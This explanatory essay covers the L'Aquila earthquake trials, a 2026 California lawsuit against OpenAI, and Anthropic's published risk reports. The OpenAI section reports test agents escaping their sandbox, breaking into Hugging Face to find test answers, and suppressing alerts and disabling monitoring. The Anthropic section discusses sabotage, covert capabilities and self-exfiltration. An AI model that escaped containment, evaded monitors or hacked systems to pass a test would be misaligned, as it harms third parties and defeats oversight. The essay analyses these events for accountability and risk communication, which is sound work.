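Earthquakes had largely destroyed L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. In October 2008 a swarm, a run of small earthquakes with no single large one, began there. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports the prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March.

Before the L'Aquila earthquake, Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, was predicting earthquakes from levels of radon, a gas that seeps out of rock. Nobody has shown that this method works. According to *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014), he told the authorities on 29 March that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near Sulmona, 70 km southeast of L'Aquila. The warning leaked and frightened people. Anyone who had fled from Sulmona to L'Aquila would have moved towards the earthquake. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*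 (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts at least two of his predictions as false alarms and reports no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

On 30 March a shock of magnitude 4.1, the strongest so far, shook the city. The mayor closed a school and evacuated several public buildings. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientists that advises the government, in L'Aquila the next day. The department said in a press note that the aim was to give citizens all the available information. In an intercepted phone call that the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano published, Bertolaso told a regional official that he wanted to shut up "any imbecile" and calm people's worries.

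### What the scientists said and what residents heard

The meeting lasted about an hour. Enzo Boschi, president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, said that an earthquake like that of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could totally exclude it. According to the Italian minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano also published, the commission's vice-president, Franco Barberi, concluded that there was no reason to consider a sequence of small shocks a precursor of a strong one. In the English version that Jordan and colleagues give, he denied only that such a sequence was a "sure" precursor. The difference matters because small shocks make a large one more likely, though they are never a sure sign of one.

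By Boschi's account, nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake, so residents could not have read either statement. They had heard Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of civil protection, in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting. He said there was "no danger" and that scientists had assured him the tremors were favourable because they kept discharging energy. When the journalist suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red.

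The tremors before the earthquake released too little energy for the discharge theory to hold. Each step of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the magnitude 6.3 earthquake released roughly 2,000 times as much as the shock of 30 March. The prosecutor counted 304 tremors from January to 5 April, almost all of them far weaker than that shock. Even if all had been as strong, they would have released only about 15% of the energy of the main earthquake.

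It is unclear where De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer, got the idea. His lawyer said that he was repeating what the scientists had told him. Two of them, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with it. Alexander writes that Boschi's institute had itself said that the energy would dissipate in small shocks. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues, in *The l'Aquila trial*, reply that the reassurance came neither from the experts' meeting nor from the institute's official reports.

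After the meeting, De Bernardinis and Barberi held a press conference with the mayor and a regional official. The commission did not issue its usual formal statement. Boschi was not invited to the press conference and learned of it only after returning to Rome.

"No danger" was a false reassurance whether or not the swarm signalled a larger earthquake, because the official 2004 hazard map already placed L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones. The scientists' own statements were more careful, but they left out the information about unsafe buildings and the advice on what to do that residents most needed. A survey Barberi compiled in 1999 had listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Prosecutors said the meeting had hardly discussed the buildings, and Boschi himself wrote later in 2009 that it had not discussed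 "even minimally" what anyone should do.

### Why some residents stayed indoors

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 shock shook L'Aquila, and another followed after midnight. Many families there customarily went outside after a tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, had done this as a boy. This time he talked it over with his wife and daughter, remembered the official assurances, and stayed inside with them. The main earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m., and his wife and daughter died when their building collapsed.

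Prosecutors argued that 29 named victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance (Alexander gives 26). Their main expert on this point was Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist at the University of L'Aquila, who analysed the witnesses' testimony, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*. He argued that the official message had displaced the old custom.

Some of this testimony is quite persuasive. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, said his family had taken refuge in the castle grounds after the 30 March shock. On 5 April they felt a shock of similar strength, recalled officials saying the tremors would not get any stronger, and stayed at home. His wife and two daughters died. The reassurance had come between the two shocks, so it may well explain the change. However, the first shock came in the afternoon and the second near bedtime, and people may also have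 grown tired of going out.

*The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, an article from Science in the net, objects that much of the case depended on relatives' memories, years later, of why people who died had stayed indoors. The testimony also cannot show how many people stayed in without hearing any reassurance. Vittorini recalled that old people went out that night, while those who relied on television, the internet and science stayed in. A broadcast message would produce that pattern, but the evidence for it here is one man's impression.

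Alexander investigated a case that linked official advice more directly to deaths. A family of three went outside after the midnight shock, and civil protection workers advised them to go home. The parents went back to bed and died, while their daughter slept in the car and survived. The advice very likely mattered here, but it came from workers on the street that night rather than from the interview.

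### The trials

The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, accused the seven defendants of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" and of failing in a legal duty to assess the risk, including the state of the buildings. He said he knew nobody could predict earthquakes. Many people outside Italy nevertheless thought he had charged them with failing to predict one, and more than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter to the Italian president making that complaint. Alexander, who knew all seven, concludes that the court tried them as public officials, not as scientists.

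On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* puts the compensation he ordered at €7.8 million. In written reasons of more than 900 pages, Billi called the experts' analysis "superficial, approximate and generic". He also wrote that science was not on trial, as Research Professional News' *Science not on trial, says L'Aquila judge* (2013) reported.

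The critics had misunderstood the charge, but Boschi's lawyer raised a better objection to convicting the scientists, asking how words spoken at the meeting could have killed anyone when no one had published them. Billi answered that the experts had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation".

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) summarises the court's reasons. The judges accepted that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but they blamed only De Bernardinis for it. They thought the legal duties Picuti relied on were too vague, and that the trial court should have judged the experts by the science of the time. They said the experts had no reason then to think the swarm had raised the risk, because researchers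 had taken that idea seriously only since L'Aquila.

This last argument is weak. In a 1988 study of swarms in three other parts of Italy, the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within days about 2% of the time. The U.S. Geological Survey had also been using possible foreshocks to estimate short-term risk in California for nearly two decades. The court's stronger reason for acquitting the scientists was that residents had acted on what someone else said.

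The supreme court upheld both decisions on 20 November 2015. The experts' message had been that the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the court's prosecutor had called this message "neutral" and therefore not reassuring. She argued that it should have made De Bernardinis more cautious. Bertolaso was tried separately for manslaughter over the phone call and later acquitted.

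Criminal liability may do little to make officials more accurate, because an official who fears prosecution for either false reassurance or a false alarm has good reason to say as little as possible. Boschi said after the charges that scientists "have to shut up", and he stopped giving journalists his opinion. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, ordered the evacuation of several villages in Tuscany during an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake came, and prosecutors investigated him for causing panic.

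### A risk that had risen but was still small

Jordan and colleagues report later estimates of the danger on the eve of the earthquake. In one model, where each shock can trigger others, an earthquake of this size was 5 to 25 times as likely as usual over a wide area, and about 100 times as likely close to the swarm. The chance for that day was still well below 1%. Another method, based on how often past shocks turned out to be foreshocks, gives a chance of about 0.8% over three days. These estimates are rough, and nobody in L'Aquila had them at the time.

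Boschi's "unlikely" was correct on any of these figures, but it would also have been correct on almost any other day since 1703, so residents could not learn from it that the danger had changed. Saying only that an earthquake was "a hundred times more likely" would also have been misleading, because many listeners would have concluded that one was coming. Residents needed both the current chance and the usual one, and some idea of what to do.

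A simple rule for the last part is to take a precaution when

$$P > \frac{C}{L}$$

where *P* is the probability of the harm, *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss without it. Jordan and colleagues note that nobody had studied these costs systematically for earthquakes, so the example below depends on some assumptions.

Suppose a destructive earthquake hits the city once in 1,000 years, which is within the range geologists infer. The chance on an ordinary night is then about 1 in 365,000. A hundredfold increase makes it 1 in 3,650. A chance of 0.8% over three days is about 1 in 375 a night. The earthquake killed roughly 1 person for every 240 residents of the city, so take the chance of death in a typical building as 1 in 250, and suppose it is 1 in 20 in a fragile one. Value a life at €3 million and a cold night in the car at €30 per person.

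| Chance of a destructive earthquake that night | Expected loss per person indoors, typical building | Expected loss per person indoors, fragile building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365,000 (ordinary night) | €0.03 | €0.41 |
| 1 in 3,650 (hundredfold increase) | €3 | €41 |
| 1 in 375 (foreshock method) | €32 | €400 |

On an ordinary night, everyone should stay in bed. If the chance of an earthquake rises a hundredfold, people in fragile buildings should go outside, even though the chance is still less than 0.03%. On the higher estimate, even people in typical buildings have about as much to lose by staying in as by going out. For someone in a fragile building, going outside is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 5,000 (0.02%), so being told that "the chance is under 1%" isn't enough to decide whether to go.

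The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a night outdoors costs €60, then on the lower estimate people in fragile buildings should stay indoors. The cost also adds up over a long swarm. Sleeping outside every night from January to 5 April would have cost nearly €3,000, mostly on nights when the risk was lower than in the table.

An official deciding for a whole city has a harder problem. If Grandori's 2% applied to L'Aquila, evacuating everyone after each medium-sized shock would have been a false alarm 49 times in 50, and people might have stopped listening. Without ordering an evacuation, officials could still have told people which kinds of building were most dangerous and that the old custom of going outside was sensible. John Mutter, an American seismologist who refused to sign the open letter, thought they should at least have reminded people of their earthquake drills.

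### Routine forecasts and how scientists test them

Two weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government authorised the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, chaired by Jordan. In its first published findings, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), the commission recommended giving the public earthquake probabilities continuously, including when they are low. People would then learn how the probabilities normally vary, and officials would not have to decide during a scare whether to say anything.

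The commission also wanted the authorities to fix in advance which probabilities would trigger which actions. Scientists would estimate the hazard, and civil authorities would decide how to protect people. In L'Aquila, De Bernardinis was responsible for managing public alarm and also told the public what the science meant. The commission proposed an independent panel of experts to evaluate the forecasts, but the panel would report to the head of civil protection, which would make it less independent than Britain's Food Standards Agency, which can publish its own advice to ministers.

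When scientists give only a probability, someone still has to turn it into advice. Otherwise, residents must decide for themselves whether to sleep in the car, and most of them do not know how their building would behave in an earthquake.

Aftershocks are the easiest earthquakes to forecast because they follow fairly regular patterns. Larger earthquakes produce more of them, and their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, so the tenth day has about a tenth as many as the first. Boschi's institute began producing daily aftershock forecasts on 7 April 2009 as a scientific experiment, and later tests showed that they had tracked the sequence well. Italy had its first official system for short-term forecasts by 2014. After many larger earthquakes, the US Geological Survey publishes the chance of further shocks over periods from a day to a year.

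Researchers test such forecasts through an international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which started its Italian trials in August 2009 with more than 30 models. The organisers fix the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring method before a trial begins. Scientists cannot change their models after submitting them or take part in scoring them. These rules serve as a resolution criterion because they define in advance what counts as success and who judges it.

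Small earthquakes make the testing much faster. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so a region that has one magnitude 6 earthquake can expect about 1,000 of magnitude 3. A model that repeatedly gets the number of small shocks wrong will lose credibility within months. Success with small shocks is weaker evidence about large ones, though, because some faults may not follow the general pattern, and most regional records are too short to include many large earthquakes.

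## OpenAI on the containment of its test models, 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards or monitoring. The suit is partly about what OpenAI told the public about its own experiments, much as the Italian trial was about what officials had told the residents of L'Aquila.

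AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI has admitted this, but not that its earlier statements were misleading.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". Those are the state's words, and the complaint does not present them as a quotation from OpenAI. OpenAI's own wording before July was narrower.

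### What OpenAI had said before July 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, contains the published rules by which the company judges and limits the dangers of its models. OpenAI announced the new version with a promise about how it would check its safeguards. In March 2026 it described how it monitored the coding agents its own staff use, and IT Brief UK reported the figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, public by late May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's AI transparency law.

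| Statement | Kind | Who could have proved it false before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI will require staff to "monitor security and event logs continuously", with "24x7 on-call staff", for High capability models | Practice that can be checked, once such a model exists | OpenAI or its security auditors, by setting off a mock alert at night |
| April 2025: its required defences include "workload isolation" | Practice that can be checked | Testers trying to break out, or staff who saw an agent get out |
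| April 2025: models able to bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could compromise its control of other risks | Forecast (a warning) | Nobody, since it says only what could happen |
| April 2025: OpenAI will "verify their effectiveness in dedicated Safeguards Reports" | Forecast of its own conduct | OpenAI staff, who would know if a report was missing |
| April 2025: "We build for safety at every step" | General expression of care | Nobody |
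| March 2026: no alert of the highest severity in five months of monitoring coding agents (as reported) | Practice that can be checked | OpenAI, or an outside evaluator with access to the logs |
| By late May 2026: "environments are continuously monitored" | Practice that can be checked | Any employee who knew of an unmonitored environment |

The rule on logs is the firmest of these. It applies to models with High capability. In hacking, that includes any model that can automatically find and exploit useful flaws in software. The July incident is strong evidence that the main model involved could do this. But security staff can watch logs around the clock without examining what each agent in a test is trying to do.

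The framework was much vaguer about containing a model that misbehaves. It gave examples of safeguards, including sandboxes (isolated computers where an agent can work without reaching anything outside), limits on internet access, and a second AI to watch the first, but OpenAI told readers not to treat these as a definitive list. The framework required safeguards of this general kind before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking capability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reads the rule the same way, but adds "probably". A test may not count as a deployment, so OpenAI may never have firmly promised to use these safeguards in tests like July's.

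OpenAI had also disclosed part of what the state now criticises. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removes protections from models while it experiments on them. The 2025 framework says that OpenAI measures dangerous abilities using versions of its models that almost never refuse a request. There is a good reason for this, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But the lack of refusals is also a reason to monitor these versions more closely, and nothing in the framework suggested that OpenAI would monitor them less.

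The March 2026 statement was the most precise. OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions without an alert at the highest level, which it reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, many of them staged by OpenAI's testers, had triggered moderate alerts. Even if "tens of millions" meant only 10 million, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 top-level alerts per 10 million sessions.

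That limit applies only to coding sessions and to behaviour the monitor can recognise. OpenAI had some evidence that the monitor could recognise such behaviour, since it had flagged every case that employees reported separately. But the figures did not cover agents practising attacks with their safeguards reduced, just as Bernanke's figures on prime and fixed-rate mortgages did not show how alt-A loans would perform. Someone who read in March that OpenAI monitored its internal agents could easily have assumed that it also monitored the most dangerous tests.

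### What both sides accept and what they dispute

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has admitted this, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI's fullest account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. The agents were taking a very difficult hacking test and broke in to look for the answers. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was unaffected.

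OpenAI also admits that it missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, but nobody has yet shown that the company ignored them.

OpenAI's most damaging admission is that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the attack. These systems read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and raise an alarm at signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well monitoring would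 have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved at least some of the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

The two sides disagree about who discovered the problem. The state alleges that OpenAI itself claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. In its August account, OpenAI said that an alert on its own network on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face.

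Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so OpenAI may have needed that announcement to connect the break-in to its agents. The state may also have a private statement from OpenAI that differs from the public ones. The claim that OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim is an allegation until one side produces the messages. In both accounts, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

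The attack lasted about two and a half days according to the complaint, and four and a half according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Both accounts include about 17,600 actions by the agents, so they probably measure from different starting points. The state also alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

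The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, the figure that attracted most attention. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply to the suit, which does not dispute the figure. This is a reported admission, because OpenAI made it to the state and the public has only the state's account.

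The figure is also hard to interpret without a definition or a total number of tests. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI counts a model "evading the controls" of its developer as a loss of control. By that standard, both an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and the attack on Hugging Face could count. Eighty brief lapses in ten million test runs would be much less concerning than eighty serious ones in a thousand.

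On 28 July OpenAI had reported that its review "to date" had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, although the agents had used a few accounts on other services. That statement was reasonably careful, and the 80 incidents do not contradict it if the others were smaller. But the state alleges that later discoveries include attacks on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If any of those attacks proves comparable to the July attack, OpenAI's July finding was wrong, though perhaps reasonable given what it knew then.

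### Testing OpenAI's words before the attack

OpenAI's closest statement to the state's "constant oversight" is "Environments are continuously monitored", which appears in a passage about security measures to keep outsiders from stealing models and data. If it referred only to that kind of security, it may have been true. The alert of 19 July shows that OpenAI was monitoring at least some of the activity on its research network, but the alert came more than a week after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems.

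A reader could also take the sentence to mean that OpenAI watched what its agents did in every environment. On that reading it was false by July at the latest, because OpenAI was running hacking tests without its chain-of-thought monitors. An employee could have discovered this in an afternoon by comparing a list of current tests with a list of active monitors, but nobody outside the company could have done so without access to both lists. A regulator would have had to ask specifically which tests involving OpenAI's most capable models ran without a monitor that read their reasoning.

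The claim of isolation was easier to disprove because the evidence already existed. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent had reached the open internet from a supposedly closed environment by 26 May, and an internal team saw such access that month. OpenAI had sensibly tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that the tests had missed. The company then had an observation that contradicted its confidence in the sandbox, as the shuttle's engineers did when they found more erosion than their model allowed.

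It is much less clear that anyone knowingly published a falsehood. The Frontier Governance Framework may have been written without knowledge of what the research team saw in late May, and by OpenAI's account even the leaders handling the July security incident did not grasp it. The written statements also left considerable room for interpretation. On the evidence now public, the sentence about monitoring was a false reassurance if it covered the test environments, and a misleadingly broad one if it did not.

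OpenAI's wording did not improve immediately. In its disclosure of 21 July, the company wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", a few lines before explaining that agents had escaped from one. The phrase probably misled few readers, since the whole post was about the escape. But it described how OpenAI had designed the environment, and the company already knew that the design had failed.

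OpenAI had been more candid the day before, in a post on models that work for long periods. It acknowledged that an unreleased model "often kept trying" when it met a restriction, and that the model sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's post also described a new monitor that had caught considerably more misbehaviour in a replay of a small set of earlier cases. OpenAI now says it discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, the day the post appeared. It is not publicly known whether the people who wrote the post knew about the link.

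### OpenAI's answer and the changes it has made

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since July made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

The first point may help OpenAI if a court asks whether it took less care than its competitors. But it is a weak answer to the charge of misleading people, because if every lab finds its test models hard to contain, every lab has a reason to say so. OpenAI could make a better argument from its own framework, in which it warned in 2025 that capable models might bypass sandboxes and monitors. However, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and can use the same passage as evidence for that claim.

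OpenAI has made several of its new commitments specific enough to check. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack, uses tools in training or testing. A single unmonitored run would break this rule. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average pace of the July attack, the agents would have taken about 80 to 150 actions in that time, depending on which estimate of the attack's length is right. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut the agents down automatically.

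The company also reports that it has built more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and set clearer rules on who can stop a run. It shut down and encrypted the research model and paused some training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, was still on hold in August. The state alleges a later, shorter pause for the company's most capable models, from 25 September to 1 October.

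These are mostly OpenAI's own descriptions. Its security advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped check its account of the incident, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of how the models behaved. These checks are decent evidence about what happened in July, but they cannot show whether OpenAI will follow its new rules. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. That is encouraging about the technology, but it makes the decision to run the tests without those safeguards look worse.

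Some evidence also suggests that monitoring alone will not be enough. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He adds that a month later OpenAI published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If an agent can switch off its monitor, the absence of alerts is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

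### The legal claims

The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and cites two California laws. The first, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unfair competition, which includes unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim. The wording and its likely audience therefore matter, and OpenAI can argue that readers of a technical framework would have noticed its qualifications.

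The second law, section 3494 of the Civil Code, lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe tests put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. This claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it could succeed even if everything OpenAI published was accurate. OpenAI could also defeat this claim by showing that its tests are now safe enough, but still lose the separate claim about what it told the public.

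The front of the complaint cites two laws, neither of which is California's AI transparency law. The state could still rely on the transparency law within its first claim, because a plaintiff can use the unfair competition law to pursue breaches of other laws. Neither Boone nor Headwaters Wire mentions such an argument. The argument might also be harder to make, since OpenAI's framework under the transparency law covers models used inside the company only "in some cases".

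Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading communication separately.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says it received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over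 AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But Pusateri describes the company's dealings with the office as constructive. A judge can settle the dispute by comparing the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over.

The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated in a newsletter on 22 November that the company had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). To prove this, he will need evidence of who at OpenAI saw the warning signs in May and what they did next.

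## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has set out its main reassurances in risk reports, which are a developer's published assessments of how dangerous its current models are. Each is a long argument that ends in a rating, unlike OpenAI's assurances about its tests, which were scattered through frameworks and blog posts. Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review several of the reports. The one published in August 2026 is 186 pages long and rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as "low".

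### From "very low" to "low"

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties it expected under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model, acting on its own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has given a similar rating in each report since.

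| Document | Rating of the risk from misaligned models |
|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Risk report, February 2026 | "very low" |
| Update on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Risk report, August 2026 | "low" |

In the April update, Anthropic thought the risk had risen and warned that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, but the grade stayed at "very low". The scale is so coarse that someone who followed only the grades would have missed the increase.

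The risk being rated also changed. The chapter called "Sabotage" in February became "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The pilot report listed nine ways a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company. The August list has eight and omits leaks that sabotage the developer. These revisions may be sensible, but they make the ratings harder to compare.

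Even a careful reviewer can mix up the two grades. The executive summary of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from the two models is "low", while the detailed assessment agrees that it is "very low". The inconsistency made little difference at the time, but less than ten months later, the change from one phrase to the other was the main news in Anthropic's August report.

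### How the August argument works

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through its argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic splits the total expected harm from misaligned behaviour by type of misalignment. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it exists. It is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. It is *severe* if it could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe.

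For each type *i*, Anthropic then multiplies three factors:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here *P* is the chance that this type of misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so its result depends entirely on the values that go into it, which Anthropic gives in words.

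| Type of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would the harm be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | "likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "very unlikely" to exist | "somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm "low" | "likely" |

Anthropic supports these grades with three further claims. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer's wishes without leaving evidence. It also argues that its list of eight routes is sufficient, and that the risk from misalignment deliberately put into a model is "low".

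None of these claims comes with a number. Anthropic defines its technical terms at some length, but the definitions Mowshowitz reviews cover words such as "severe" and "pervasive", not "low" or "unlikely". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims in general are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove.

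### What two readers could make of "low"

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%. Both treat "very unlikely" as a tenth of their own figure for "low", and both read "likely to be mitigated" as a low chance that mitigation fails. For simplicity, they agree that mitigation of pervasive misalignment would fail 40% of the time and that such a failure would cause a catastrophe.

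| Source of risk | If "low" means 1% | If "low" means 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 40% = 0.04% | 1% × 40% = 0.4% |
| Total | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700 | 2.4%, or about 1 in 42 |

The readers disagree about "low" by a factor of 10 but about the total by a factor of 40, because multiplying two vague grades also multiplies the disagreement. They would also set different priorities, since pervasive misalignment accounts for two-thirds of the danger for the first reader and a sixth for the second. Both could read all 186 pages, accept every claim, and still disagree about whether Anthropic should be running these models.

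The total must also include deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic grades "low" as a whole. If "low" means the same there as elsewhere, this adds 1 percentage point for the first reader and 10 for the second, far more than everything in the table. Mowshowitz also notes that this grade alone keeps the overall risk from being less than "low". Anthropic may use "low" for a much smaller probability when it describes a whole risk than when it describes one factor, but readers can't tell.

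Combining evidence into a single grade is also difficult. Anthropic gives four arguments for rating pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It says that, taken separately, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current models' behaviour each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experience of training models to misbehave on purpose and the way it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

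Four weaker grades can add up to a stronger one if the arguments are independent. Say "unlikely" means 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{441}$$

which is a chance of about 0.2%. But if all four arguments would fail for the same reason, the answer may be no better than 10%. They do share an assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models had strong covert capabilities after all, many of its other claims would fail too. The true figure on these assumptions is therefore probably somewhere between 0.2% and 10%, a wide range for something called "very unlikely".

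### Why Anthropic raised the rating

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one reason Anthropic had become less confident in its risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's reasoning still put the risk from the eight routes at "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less certain of that reasoning.

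This was the right direction to move. A small number at the end of a long argument is only as good as the argument, so a fair estimate has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Take the first reader's total of 0.06%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.06\% + 0.1 \times 5\% \approx 0.55\%$$

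or about nine times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The supervisors who ran the American bank stress tests gave no such allowance for errors in their loss projections. Anthropic made one, although only by changing a word.

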